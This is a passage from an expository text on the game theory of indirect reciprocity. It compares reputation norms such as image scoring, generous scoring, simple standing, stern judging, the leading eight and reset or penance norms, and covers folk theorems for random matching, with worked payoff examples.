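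### How noise narrows the favourable case

When observers sometimes record cooperation as defection, g < l is not always enough to sustain cooperation. The further conditions use payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0. On this scale, the price example has g = 0.5 and l = 1.5, and the two-way donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 has g = l = 0.5.

The trouble is that punishing others uses up clean records. Suppose that a share m of players have clean records and cooperate only with each other, while all the rest defect for good. Newcomers start clean and replace those who leave, and δ is the chance of staying for another period. If a clean player loses her record with probability p per period, then

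Δ = δm/(1 − δ + δp) and (1 − δ)(1 − m) = δmp,

where the second equation says that as many bad players leave as clean players turn bad. Together they give Δ = m(1 − m)/p. If observers record every defection, a clean player loses her record whenever she meets a bad partner, so p is at least 1 − m and Δ is at most m. A clean record is therefore worth less than a single round of mutual cooperation, and g must be below 1. Without mistakes, everyone can stay clean and nobody has to punish, so this limit disappears.

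Clark and colleagues show that cooperation can also survive when g is 1 or more, if l is greater than g + g². In their strategies, a player who would turn bad with her next recorded defection cooperates with everybody, even with partners who are about to defect. Such players lose l when their partners defect, but they turn bad more slowly, which leaves fewer bad players for the rest to punish. There cannot be too many of them, or a lifelong defector would do better than everyone else by exploiting them.

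In the table, "yes" means that cooperation can become nearly universal when mistakes or committed players are very rare and players are very patient or long-lived. Clark and colleagues consider only strict equilibria in which no two matched players would both prefer another equilibrium of their meeting.

| Payoffs, with mutual cooperation worth 1 | Heller and Mohlin, two or more acts seen | Clark and colleagues, noisy records |
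|---|---|---|
| g > l | No | No |
| g = l | Yes, but not evolutionarily stable | No |
| g < l and g < 1 | Yes | Yes |
| g ≥ 1 and g < l ≤ g + g² | Yes | No |
| g ≥ 1 and l > g + g² | Yes | Yes |

Raising the traders' low price from 6 to 8 gives g = 3 and l = 4, which moves them to the fourth row. The two results differ there because Heller and Mohlin's players punish a single defection only some of the time, so punishment doesn't spread. Players will randomize like this only if they are indifferent between punishing and not punishing, which a strict equilibrium rules out. When players observe only one act, Heller and Mohlin's result also requires g to be at most 1.

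### Generous scoring

The donation game itself, with g equal to l, needs some other repair. One is to forgive a fixed share of refusals. Donors always help a recipient who helped last time, and help one who refused with probability q. In the basic model, an act of help costs c and brings b next period. After a refusal a player can expect only qb. The two choices are equally good when

−c + δb = δqb, or q = 1 − c/(δb).

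For b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, this gives q = 0.63. For q to be a valid probability, δ must be at least c/b, so the minimum δ for generous scoring is no higher than for the best possible norm.

Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, introduced generous scoring as a counterpart to generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a partner's refusals in the same way. Their formula for generous tit-for-tat is also 1 − c/(δb), but there δ is the chance that the same pair will meet again. For generous scoring in a very large population, their formula approaches 1 − c/[b(1 − 2ε)], where ε is the chance of misreading an act. When information is unreliable, donors must be less generous, because helping stays worthwhile only if they more often punish the refusals they see.

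Generosity also shortens the chains of bad reputations that ruin image scoring. Donors now refuse a bad player only 37% of the time, so most chains end quickly. If the community misjudges 1% of acts and donors adjust q so that helping and refusing remain equally good, about 1.6% of players are bad in the long run, compared with half under image scoring.

Ann is still indifferent between helping and defecting. If she always helps, she earns 2 per period, which totals 20 at δ = 0.9. If she never helps, she earns 3 in the first period and an average of 1.89 in each later one, which also totals 20. Glynatsi and colleagues identify a whole class of norms under which every rare deviator earns the same payoff, and call them equalizer norms. Because nobody loses by deviating, the population can drift towards unconditional help, and defectors can then spread as they do under image scoring.

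In simulations where players copied successful strategies, Schmid and colleagues found that indirect reciprocity evolved when pairs met only occasionally, information was reliable and new strategies appeared rarely. Cooperation declined quickly once more than about one new strategy appeared per generation.

### Looking at more than the last act

Image scoring also becomes more stable if donors see several past acts. *Evolutionary stability of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* models donors who see n random acts from the recipient's past and help if no more than i of them were refusals. Intended help sometimes fails, and players don't discount future payoffs. With n = 1, cooperation always breaks down. For any n of 2 or more, each rule that tolerates between 1 and n − 1 refusals can resist invasion by rules with any other tolerance level, if failures are rare enough and c/b falls within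 a certain range.

Suppose donors see two of a recipient's past acts and refuse only if both were refusals, and a tenth of intended help fails. Players then help in 89% of meetings, close to the maximum of 90%. Under the paper's formulas, this rule is stable when b is between about 2.8 and 5.3 times c, which includes b = 3 and c = 1. The more often a player refuses, the greater the risk of showing two refusals at once, while refusing less often brings less and less extra help.

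This mechanism depends on mistakes. When only 1% of attempts to help fail, almost everyone has a clean past and an occasional refusal has little consequence for the donor. The rule is then stable only if b is between about 25 and 50 times c. Mixtures of neighbouring tolerance levels fill many of the gaps between the stable ranges, especially when donors see many acts.

The result also depends on which competing strategies the model includes. In the donation game, a donor's payoff depends on how often she refuses to help, not on whom she refuses. A player who ignores records and helps at random therefore earns exactly as much as one who discriminates, provided both help equally often. Heller and Mohlin include such strategies and find that always defecting is the only evolutionarily stable outcome when g equals l.

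Three reputation levels work in a similar way. Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda (2013), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations*, let players be good, neutral or bad, and move them up one level for helping and down one for refusing. A good player who refuses a bad recipient becomes only neutral, and most donors still help her. She will probably meet a good recipient next time and recover by helping him. Someone who always refuses sinks to bad. With both kinds of error at 2%, cooperation stays above 94%, but the stable population depends on b/c:

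- Between 1.9 and 8.2, players who refuse only bad recipients coexist with players who refuse only neutral ones.
- Between 8.2 and 12.5, everyone refuses only bad recipients.
- Above 12.5, players who refuse only bad recipients coexist with unconditional helpers.

A player who watches her own reputation can invade these populations by refusing to help when she is good and helping otherwise. She alternates between good and neutral, so she always receives help but helps only half the time. Tanabe and colleagues could keep such players out by having a refusal move a good player straight to bad half of the time. They tested this only against such players and rules that depend on the recipient's reputation, so a player who helps at random could still do as well as the residents.

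### Walking away

A community can avoid this difficulty if players may leave a match. Suppose two players meet for the two-way donation game, and both get 0 if either leaves. Leaving a partner who is ready to help forfeits b − c, so nobody is tempted to leave without cause, and the community need not penalize leaving. Only staying and refusing to help gives a player a bad record. If everyone leaves matches with players who have bad records, a player with a clean record prefers to help whenever δ is at least c/b.

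Clark and colleagues call such an act an unprofitable punishment. They prove that it can sustain nearly full cooperation with first-order records when players live long and mistakes are rare. The payoff from leaving must be below that of mutual cooperation, above that of a lone cooperator and no higher than that of mutual defection. For the equilibrium to be strict, cooperating with a partner who leaves must also be slightly worse than leaving. They connect the result to a dispute about human evolution. Some researchers argue that people must have had a taste for punishing to enforce cooperation, and others that people simply avoided cheats. The theorem supports the second view, since avoidance needs no information about whom a person avoided or why.

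Punishers can get the same effect by visibly giving something up when they defect. If g is less than l, a sacrifice larger than g but smaller than l makes defecting unattractive against a cooperator but still worthwhile against a defector. In the market with prices of 10 and 8, a trader could match a known undercutter's price, give away 3.5, and keep a clean record.

Neither method helps in a one-way donation game. A donor who walks away saves c just as a refuser does, and one who gives up more than c to punish loses more than she would by helping. The record then has to distinguish between recipients. Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if observers see only how a player treated partners who cooperated. If observers instead see both players' acts in every sampled meeting, cooperation requires g to be less than (l + 1)/2, or b more than twice c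 in the two-way donation game, because they also see defections against defectors and can't ignore them.

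## Simple standing and stern judging: allowing justified refusals

Simple standing and stern judging both let donors refuse a bad recipient and stay good, which is the simplest way to make a donor's record depend on the recipient's reputation. Both use the same action rule as image scoring and differ from it only in how they judge donors who meet a bad recipient.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
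|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Under stern judging, a donor is good exactly when her last act followed the action rule, so the norm is a reputation reset with only two levels. Simple standing is more lenient, because a donor who helps a bad recipient breaks the action rule but stays good.

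### The same threshold, different margins

As under image scoring, a good reputation next period is worth b more than a bad one. When Ann meets a good recipient, both norms assign the same reputations as image scoring, so she is willing to help if δb ≥ c.

Now suppose she meets Ben, who is bad. Under simple standing she will be good next period whatever she does, so she compares δV(good) for refusing with −c + δV(good) for helping. Refusing is better by c. Under stern judging, helping Ben would make her bad, so she compares δV(good) with −c + δV(bad), and refusing is better by c + δb. Both differences are positive for any δ. Only the condition for good recipients can fail, so both norms are perfect equilibria exactly when δ ≥ c/b.

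The table shows how much a donor gains by following each norm instead of deviating once, with the values for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

| Meeting | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a good recipient | δb − c = 1.7 | δb − c = 1.7 | δb − c = 1.7 |
| Refusing a bad recipient | c − δb = −1.7 | c = 1 | c + δb = 3.7 |

These comparisons hold whatever share of the community is good. Even if everybody were bad, all donors would refuse for one period and become good by doing so, and everybody would help from the next period on.

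The larger margin under stern judging matters if Ann has a reason to help Ben that the model leaves out. Suppose Ben could pay her to break the norm. Help is worth 3 to him, and under simple standing she would accept anything above 1, so they could agree on a price. If such deals were common, a bad reputation would cost its holder only the price of the bribe, which might be too little to keep people helping. Under stern judging she would want more than 3.7, which is more than the help is worth to him. In general, a bribe is not worthwhile for him if δ is above 1 − c/b, or 2/3 in this example.

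### How bad reputations die out

Both norms also prevent the chains of bad reputations that undermine image scoring. If the community wrongly marks Ben as bad, the next donor refuses him and stays good, while Ben regains his good reputation by following the norm himself. He misses out on help once, and the mistake doesn't damage anyone else's reputation. When 1% of acts are misjudged and 1% of intended help fails, about 98% of players are good in the long run under either norm, compared with 34% under image scoring.

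A community needs justified refusals to recover from its mistakes, but donors can be willing to punish without them, as a norm called shunning shows. Under shunning, as Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2021) define it in *The complexity of human cooperation under indirect reciprocity*, a donor becomes good only by helping a good recipient. A donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whatever she does, so she may as well save c by refusing. Shunning therefore passes the one-shot deviation test whenever δ ≥ c/b. But every bad player still turns one donor bad each period, as under image scoring, and any rate of misjudgement eventually leaves half the population bad.

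### Sugden's standing

The idea that a refusal can be justified is older than image scoring. Sugden set it out in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), but his version is more demanding than simple standing. A donor in bad standing can regain good standing only by helping, even if the recipient is also in bad standing. An observer must therefore know the donor's previous reputation as well as the recipient's, which is why Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, classify standing as a third-order norm.

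Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, note that the same rule is known as contrite tit-for-tat when two players meet repeatedly. It prevents the endless alternating retaliation that a single refusal by Ben set off between him and Ann under ordinary tit-for-tat. Ann refuses once and stays in good standing, while Ben helps and regains his. Because Ann's refusal was justified, Ben has no reason to retaliate, and both help from then on.

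Without mistakes, standing has the same threshold as the two simpler norms. A bad donor who meets a bad recipient is willing to give up c for a good reputation worth b next period if δb ≥ c. Mistakes make a good reputation slightly less valuable than under simple standing. If a share g of players are good, a bad recipient still gets help from the bad donors, who make up 1 − g of the population. A good donor, however, can refuse the bad recipients whom a bad donor would have to help. The value of a good reputation is then gb + (1 − g)c, which is 2.96 instead of 3 when 98% of players are good. Requiring bad donors to help bad recipients therefore doesn't improve incentives, at least when reputations are public.

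### Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search

Ohtsuki and Iwasa checked all 4,096 third-order norms in *How should we define goodness?* (2004) and *The leading eight* (2006). They looked for norms that keep nearly everybody helping when mistakes are rare, and under which a few players with any other action rule earn less than the rest. They did not need to consider players with a different assessment rule, because reputations are public and a few players who judge differently cannot change them.

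Eight norms passed. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, sum up what they have in common in four principles:

- **Maintenance of cooperation:** good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- **Identification of defectors:** donors who refuse good recipients become bad.
- **Justified punishment:** good donors refuse bad recipients and stay good.
- **Apology and forgiveness:** bad donors help good recipients and become good again.

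These principles leave three verdicts open, and each can be good or bad, which gives the eight norms. The last column of the table follows from the verdicts before it, because a bad donor should help a bad recipient only if helping restores her reputation and refusing does not.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | What a bad donor should do with a bad recipient |
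|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad | Help |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | Help |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | Refuse |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuse |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuse |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuse |

Murase and Hilbe explain why the other verdicts are fixed. If nearly everyone is to help, nearly everyone must be good, so a good donor who helps a good recipient has to stay good. If she also stayed good after refusing him, she would have no reason to give up c. Good donors must also refuse bad recipients, since otherwise a bad reputation would carry no penalty.

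Bad reputations must then die out. A bad player soon meets a good donor and, when it is his turn to donate, a good recipient. If the good donor becomes bad for refusing him, that adds one bad player, and if he stays bad after his own turn as donor, the original one remains. The number of bad players falls only if these two encounters leave fewer than one bad player on average. With fixed verdicts, this means that the good donor must stay good and the bad player must recover. Image scoring leaves exactly one bad player, so its chains never end.

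When a bad donor meets a good recipient, she must help to recover her reputation under the leading eight, while under the secondary sixteen she recovers it by refusing. The secondary sixteen leave four verdicts open, which gives sixteen norms, none of them second-order. Murase and Hilbe checked by computer that, as long as only the donor's reputation changes, no other norm with fixed verdicts meets the requirements, however large b is.

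The secondary sixteen need b to be more than twice c. They also recover less well from mistakes, because a player who becomes bad by mistake both misses help and withholds it once. Murase and Hilbe considered failed help, misjudged donors and misjudged recipients, each occurring at the same small rate. Refusals occur at about four times that rate under the leading eight and about seven times under the secondary sixteen.

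Murase and Hilbe also studied rules that change the recipient's reputation, and found that refusals can fall from four to 2.5 times the error rate if a bad recipient becomes good again as soon as somebody has refused him. But this weakens the incentive to cooperate. A bad reputation now lasts only one round, and in their model each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in that round. A bad player loses the benefit b only as recipient, so he loses b/2 on average, and these norms too need b > 2c.

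### What happens when mistakes are common

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's results are for rare mistakes. Glynatsi and colleagues worked out which third-order norms are stable at any rate of error, with public reputations and no discounting. They start from the total long-run advantage of being good instead of bad, which they call Δv. It can be written as

Δv = (bE − cK)/(1 − S).

Here E is how much more likely a good player is than a bad one to receive help, and K is how much more likely she is to give it. S, which measures how long reputations last, is how much more likely a good donor is than a bad one to have a good reputation after her next turn. Under simple standing and stern judging, E is 1 and both K and S are 0, so Δv is b.

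A norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if it meets a condition for each of the four combinations of good or bad donor and good or bad recipient. The increase in the donor's chance of a good reputation from helping instead of refusing, multiplied by Δv, must be greater than c wherever the norm prescribes helping and less than c wherever it prescribes refusing. This is the one-shot deviation test with probabilities in place of certain verdicts.

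For simple standing and stern judging the condition is the same:

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε_DC)].

Here μ is still the rate of wrong assessments, and μₑ, the earlier ν, is the rate of failed help. The new term ε_DC is the probability that observers mistake a refusal for help, for instance because refusers hide their refusals. A donor has less to gain by helping if a refusal might be mistaken for help. With discounting, the threshold for δ is the earlier one divided by 1 − ε_DC. If all three error rates are 10%, b must be at least 1.54 times c without discounting, and the threshold for δ is 0.51 when b = 3 and c = 1.

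The two norms have the same thresholds because, with or without mistakes, the thresholds are determined by encounters with a good recipient, where both norms assign the same reputations. Glynatsi and colleagues confirmed this numerically for b = 1 and c = 0.8 by varying all three error rates and comparing each norm with the alternatives.

Staying is the norm that tolerates errors best. Under this norm, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps her existing reputation. A player who has lost her good reputation may therefore have to wait for a good recipient before she can recover it, which makes a good reputation more valuable. With all three error rates at 10%, the calculated minimum b/c is about 1.31 for staying, compared with 1.54 for simple standing and stern judging. At 1% the figures are 1.02 and 1.04, so the advantage matters only when mistakes are frequent.

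A stable norm need not produce much cooperation. The stability conditions concern only the difference an act makes to a donor's reputation, so a norm can be stable even if it gives few donors a good reputation. Suppose that 60% of donors who help a good recipient become good, as do 30% of those who refuse a bad one, and everyone else becomes bad. This norm is stable for b = 3 and c = 1, yet only 43% of meetings end in help.

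### Why simulations favour stern judging

Stern judging has often outperformed the other norms in evolutionary simulations, although its threshold is no lower than that of simple standing. In the best-known example, Pacheco and colleagues let norms evolve as well as strategies. They simulated 64 tribes of 64 people, giving each tribe one of the 256 third-order assessment rules and each person one of the 16 action rules. In every generation, each person met everyone else in the tribe once, as donor or recipient with equal probability, and helping reduced the donor's payoff by 1. Observers assigned the wrong reputation 0.1% of the time, and people failed to act as they intended equally often. Action rules with higher payoffs then spread within the tribe, with occasional mutations.

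Tribes occasionally came into conflict. In one version the tribe with the higher average payoff always won, and in others chance played a larger part. The losing tribe then adopted some of the winner's verdicts, and a few of the winner's members joined it. Pacheco and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each value of b, each with 9,000 generations to stabilize and another 1,000 to collect data. They treated a verdict as settled if it occurred at least 98% of the time, and recorded the verdicts that settled in more than half of the runs.

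The verdicts of stern judging emerged whichever kind of conflict the model used. Tribes could have evolved rules that took the donor's own reputation into account, but the winning rule ignored it. Pacheco and colleagues counted each verdict separately, so we can't tell from this result how often all of them appeared together in one run. They also compared several norms one at a time, with all 16 action rules competing. Stern judging again did best over a wide range of b, standing and simple standing did about as well as each other, and image scoring was far behind.

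Pacheco and colleagues attribute the success of stern judging to its clarity. Every meeting offers one good move and one bad move, and a single good move restores a reputation. Simple standing also always offers a good move and restores a reputation just as quickly. It differs in that a donor who meets a bad recipient is judged good whether they help or refuse.

This matters because the spread of unconditional helpers let defectors invade under image scoring. If observers misjudge 1% of acts, 99% of players are good, and with b = 3 and c = 1, people who follow either norm earn an average of 1.98 per period. An unconditional helper earns 1.97 under simple standing, because she wastes c on the occasional bad recipient. Under stern judging she also loses her good reputation each time, and earns 1.94. She therefore earns 0.01 less than norm-followers under simple standing and about 0.04 less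 under stern judging, so selection removes her roughly four times as fast under stern judging. Defectors earn the same under both norms, since they never help anybody bad.

Glynatsi and colleagues suggest the same explanation. They compared people who follow each norm with the average of all 15 alternative action rules, setting all error rates to 10%. The gap was larger under stern judging, whether the cost of helping was a fifth or three fifths of the benefit. A threshold shows only whether rare deviators lose, not how much. In a small population where people often try new strategies, a tiny loss may not stop deviators from becoming common by chance.

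Later simulations fit this account. In *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016) found that the norms that best promote cooperation depend on community size. In a conference paper the same year, they identified stern judging as the leading norm in small societies, where chance has the most influence.

In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) then asked whether more complex norms could do better. They added a fourth piece of information, the recipient's previous reputation, which raised the number of assessment rules to 65,536 and the number of action rules to 256. For each assessment rule, they simulated a population of 50 in which people copied successful action rules and sometimes tried random ones. The benefit was five times the cost, and each kind of error occurred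 1% of the time.

A norm's complexity here is the number of terms in the shortest statement of when a donor becomes good. Image scoring needs one term ("she helped"), simple standing two ("she helped, or the recipient was bad"), and stern judging four ("she helped and the recipient was good, or she refused and the recipient was bad"). Stern judging produced help in more than 90% of meetings, and no more complex norm did noticeably better. Only about 0.2% of all norms reached that level. Simple standing no longer did well, as it had when people could choose only among the 16 simpler action rules.

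Under the successful norms, donors became good by helping someone who had been good for two rounds running, and bad by refusing him. A good donor stayed good if she refused someone who had been bad for two rounds, and became bad if she helped him. Only four of the leading eight fit this pattern (L2, L5, L6 and L8). They are the four under which a good donor loses her reputation by helping a bad recipient, the same rule that gives stern judging its larger margin. Santos and colleagues identified the pattern for one set of parameter values, though the ranking of the leading eight changed little when they varied the population size, the errors and the ratio of b to c.

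In these 2018 simulations, as in the basic theory, everyone in a community shares the same norm and the same opinions, apart from small errors. When people form their opinions privately, stern judging can fail to sustain cooperation.

### Is it wrong to help the bad?

Many people would find stern judging unfair. If Ben refused somebody yesterday and Ann gives up c to help him today, the community treats her exactly as if she had refused a deserving person. This seems even worse if Ben is bad only because an observer made a mistake. Under simple standing, Ann would lose only c.

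A defender of stern judging can reply that Ben doesn't need her kindness much. He misses one act of help, and he is good again next period as long as he follows the norm. Her kindness also has a cost for everybody else, because the prospect of being refused is what keeps self-interested people helping. If a share u of donors help everyone, a bad reputation costs only (1 − u)b, and people will help the good only if

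δ(1 − u)b ≥ c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, this holds as long as no more than 63% of donors help unconditionally. The reply therefore justifies discouraging unconditional help when it threatens to become very common, but it doesn't show that a community must punish every instance. Self-interested players who work out their best choice already have sufficient reason to refuse under simple standing. The case for the harsher rule depends on people who learn by copying and experimenting, and who may drift into helping everyone if doing so barely lowers their payoff.

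Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) proposed a compromise called staying in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, because researchers still disagreed about how to judge people who refuse to help bad recipients. Under staying, a donor who meets a bad recipient is not judged. Ann could then help Ben without losing a good reputation or gaining one. Staying tolerates frequent mistakes better than stern judging does. But when most players are good, unconditional helpers lose as little under staying as under simple standing, so staying is no better than simple standing at keeping them rare.

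## Resetting a reputation to the lowest level after a deviation

Under stern judging, a player who breaks the norm misses one act of help and can be good again a period later. A community that wants a stronger deterrent can make the way back longer. Zhang and colleagues study norms that do this with reputation levels numbered from 0 to L. Newcomers start at L. A donor who does what the action rule prescribes moves up one level, or stays at L if she is already there. A donor who does anything else drops to 0, however high she stood before. From level θ she therefore moves to

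min(θ + 1, L) if she complies, and 0 if she deviates.

L is the punishment length, because a player at 0 needs L compliant periods to get back to the top.

Under this assessment rule, observers judge a donor only by whether she did what the action rule prescribes for her reputation level and the recipient's. Her reputation can drop to 0 if she refuses someone she should have helped or helps someone she should have refused. Those who are meant to punish others by refusing help therefore face the same threat as everyone else.

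When L = 1 and the action rule prescribes helping recipients at level 1 and refusing those at level 0, the norm is stern judging. Other action rules produce other norms. There are 16 possible action rules with two levels, 512 with three and 65,536 with four.

### Three ways to treat a player below the top

How patient players must be under a reset norm depends on L and on how the action rule treats players below the top level. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, so everyone except an occasional deviator is at L. A donor who should help is willing to do so if c is at most δ times the difference in value between the next level up and level 0.

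Under the mildest action rule, players refuse help only to recipients at level 0. A deviator misses help once, moves up to level 1 and then gets help from everyone. Levels 1 to L all bring the same treatment, so each is worth b more than level 0, and the threshold is c/b whatever the value of L.

A harsher rule is to help only recipients at the top. Donors at every level must follow it, so a player who has fallen to 0 has to help others for L periods while nobody helps her. We can call this penance. A longer penance is a stronger deterrent for a player at the top, because a refusal costs her b in each of the next L periods. The player at the bottom is the hardest to motivate. If she helps today she will be back at the top in L periods, and if she refuses she will get there one period later. All she gains by helping is one act of help, L periods from now, so she complies only if

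δ^L b ≥ c, or δ^L ≥ c/b.

Under exclusion, players at the top help one another, and nobody below the top gives or receives help. A player below the top complies by refusing everybody. This costs her nothing, so she has no reason to deviate, and only the incentives of players at the top matter. By refusing, such a player saves c today and loses b − c in each of the next L periods. She helps if

(b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δ^L) ≥ c.

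The table gives the lowest sufficient δ under each action rule for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Punishment length L | Refusing only level 0 | Penance | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Exclusion with L = 1 is one of the secondary sixteen norms, which explains its threshold of c/(b − c). As L grows, the threshold falls towards c/b, the lowest possible under any norm.

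A longer punishment supports cooperation under exclusion but undermines it under penance, because only penance requires a sacrifice from the punished player. If δ is 0.5 and L is 3, a player at the top who refuses to help saves 1 but loses help with a present value of 2.63, so she has a strong reason to help. A player at the bottom must give up 1 now for an act of help with a present value of 0.38, so she refuses and stays at the bottom.

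Her total future payoff leads to the same conclusion. Under penance, the total value of being at level 0 is (δ^L b − c)/(1 − δ), which is −1.25 in this example. She can always secure 0 by never helping anyone again, so she will accept penance only if the eventual return to the top is worth at least as much as the help she has to give on the way. This is again the condition δ^L ≥ c/b. At δ = 0.9 she will accept a penance of up to 10 periods, and at δ = 0.99 up to 109. An excluded player will accept an exclusion of any length, because she gives no help while she waits and her return always has some value.

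### When many people are below the top

The thresholds for exclusion depend on almost everyone else being at the top reputation level, L. Zhang and colleagues check incentives only at the long-run mix of reputations, where everyone is at L if there are no errors. In a perfect equilibrium, following the strategy must also be optimal after histories in which many people have deviated.

Suppose that half the community has just fallen to 0 and that exclusion lasts three periods. For the next two periods, a player at the top can exchange help with only half of the others, so her reputation is worth less and she has less reason to protect it. This raises the threshold for δ from 0.34 to 0.50. If nearly everyone has just fallen, the few players left at the top must wait L periods before their reputation is of any use. They will help one another only if δ^L(b − c) ≥ c. For L = 1, 2 or 3, δ must be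 at least 0.50, 0.71 or 0.79, so by this stricter test a longer exclusion makes cooperation harder to sustain.

Penance doesn't have this weakness. Donors at every level help recipients at the top, so a player at the top gets help every period no matter how many others are below her. The same holds when donors refuse only recipients at level 0. The thresholds for both rules apply after any history.

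### From the donation game to other games

Economists used labels of this kind to prove folk theorems. A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on her. In the donation game this payoff is 0, which a player can always secure by refusing to donate. The theorem also covers games in which punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, and outcomes in which some players do much better than others.

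Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite assumed that each player has a status that her current partner can see. The two partners' statuses and acts determine their statuses in the next period, so nobody needs to know what happens in the rest of the community. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite called such a norm a norm equilibrium if following it is in each player's interest and the share of players with each status stays constant over time. Kawakami (2020) restates both requirements in *Norm Equilibria in Random Matching Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*. Norm equilibrium is weaker than perfect equilibrium because it does not specify what players would do after a wave of deviations had changed the shares of players with each status. Exclusion can therefore be a norm equilibrium at values of δ at which it would break down after such a wave.

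Kandori extended the result to finite populations, where a few deviators can make up a noticeable share of the community. Hasker (2007), in *Social norms and choice*, sets out the strategy behind this result for a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator −2. These are the payoffs of the two-way donation game with b = 4 and c = 2. A player is either innocent or has one or two periods of punishment left, and any deviation sets the count back to two. The strategy prescribes the following:

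- Two innocent players help each other.
- A guilty player helps an innocent one, who refuses to help in return.
- Two guilty players refuse each other.

Everyone helps the innocent and refuses to help the guilty, which is penance with L = 2. The condition δ² ≥ 1/2 requires δ to be at least 0.71, the threshold Hasker reports. A single period of penance would require only 0.50 here. Longer punishments matter in games where a player gains more from deviating than one period of punishment can take away.

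Innocent players keep following the norm because guilty players help them and get no help in return. An innocent player gets 2 from an innocent partner and 4 from a guilty one, so other players' deviations only make her better off. She never has a reason to deviate herself, however many others do.

This advantage becomes a problem if players can choose their partners, because innocent players will seek out guilty ones. Hasker gives an example with two groups of two, in which each player meets someone from the other group. Let Ann and Carol be one group and Ben and Dan the other, and suppose that everyone except Ben deviated last period. Ben chooses his partner and is now meeting Ann. If she helps him, he will choose her again next period, and she will have to help him again for nothing. If she refuses, he will move on to Carol, who has deviated less often, and Ann will meet Dan, whom she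 doesn't have to help. By refusing, she gains 2 now and 2 next period, but loses 4 in the period after that, when she will still be doing penance instead of exchanging help. Since 2 + 2δ is greater than 4δ² for every δ below 1, she refuses however patient she is. Hasker repairs the norm by having players punish only the most recent deviator in each meeting.

### Why deviators accept punishment and others carry it out

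*Social norms, cooperation and inequality* (Dal Bó, 2007) proves four folk theorems for players who meet at random. In two, everyone sees everything, and in the other two, players see only their own matches and their partners' labels. Under each information condition, one version of the norm punishes the whole community for a deviation and another punishes only the deviator.

The simplest version punishes everyone. After any deviation, all players choose the action that holds their partner down to the floor, and they do so for T periods. A new deviation starts the count again. In the donation game this means that nobody helps anybody for T periods. The proof has three steps:

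1. **Nobody wants to start.** A deviation brings a gain once, while the punishment lowers the player's payoff for T periods. If players are patient and T is long, the gain is too small to matter.
2. **Nobody wants to interrupt the punishment.** Let P be the value of going through all T periods and then returning to normal play. A player who deviates during the punishment gets at most 0 today, because the others are holding her down, and then has to start from the beginning. Deviating is therefore worth at most δP. Complying is worth at least P, since she has at most T periods left. If P is positive, complying is better.
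3. **Some T satisfies both conditions.** T must be long enough to deter and short enough to keep P positive. Dal Bó lets T grow with δ in such a way that δ^T stays close to a fixed number below 1. The punishment then takes up a constant share of the player's discounted future, while the gain from a single deviation shrinks to nothing in comparison.

The second step is easy in the donation game, because a player whom nobody will help does best by refusing to help others anyway. In other games, the punishing action can also hurt the punisher. Firms that punish a rival by selling below cost lose money too, and they will continue only if stopping would prolong the price war.

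Punishing everybody sacrifices far more than punishing only the deviator. In a community of 1,000 people with b = 3 and c = 1, a single refusal followed by two periods without any help would reduce total payoffs by 4,000. Two periods of penance by the deviator alone would reduce them by 4. Dal Bó therefore also considers what he calls personal punishment, under which two players who have not deviated must treat each other as usual, whatever anyone else has done.

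Punishing only the deviator makes it harder to motivate the punishers. When everyone is punished together, a player who disrupts the punishment only prolongs it for herself. When only the deviator is punished, the other players carry on as normal, and some of them might already be worse off than they would be under punishment, so the threat of it wouldn't deter them. Dal Bó solves this by having the deviator "ask for forgiveness", which in a prisoner's dilemma means cooperating while the partner defects. His proof requires the punisher to earn more than the deviator by at least the highest payoff in the game. The two-way donation game meets this condition because the punisher gets b, the highest payoff, and the deviator gets −c, a difference of b + c. An innocent player is then always better off than a deviator, so she won't risk becoming one by failing to punish.

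Under this norm, a player's label is the number of punishment periods she has left. A deviator's label becomes T, then falls by one for each period she complies until it reaches 0, where it stays. This is the reset rule with the numbers reversed. If two deviators meet, the one with more periods left helps and the other refuses. If they have the same number left, both refuse. No player gains by deviating after any history, so her beliefs about the rest of the community don't matter.

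Punishing the whole community through labels is more complicated, because innocent people have to pass the punishment on. After a deviation, both the deviator and the victim receive the label T. Anyone who later meets a player with a positive label takes the higher of their two labels, minus one. The labels spread from match to match, but all expire T periods after the deviation. This version works in any game. Kandori's theorem needed a restriction on the game's payoffs, which Dal Bó explains was necessary because only deviators were punished.

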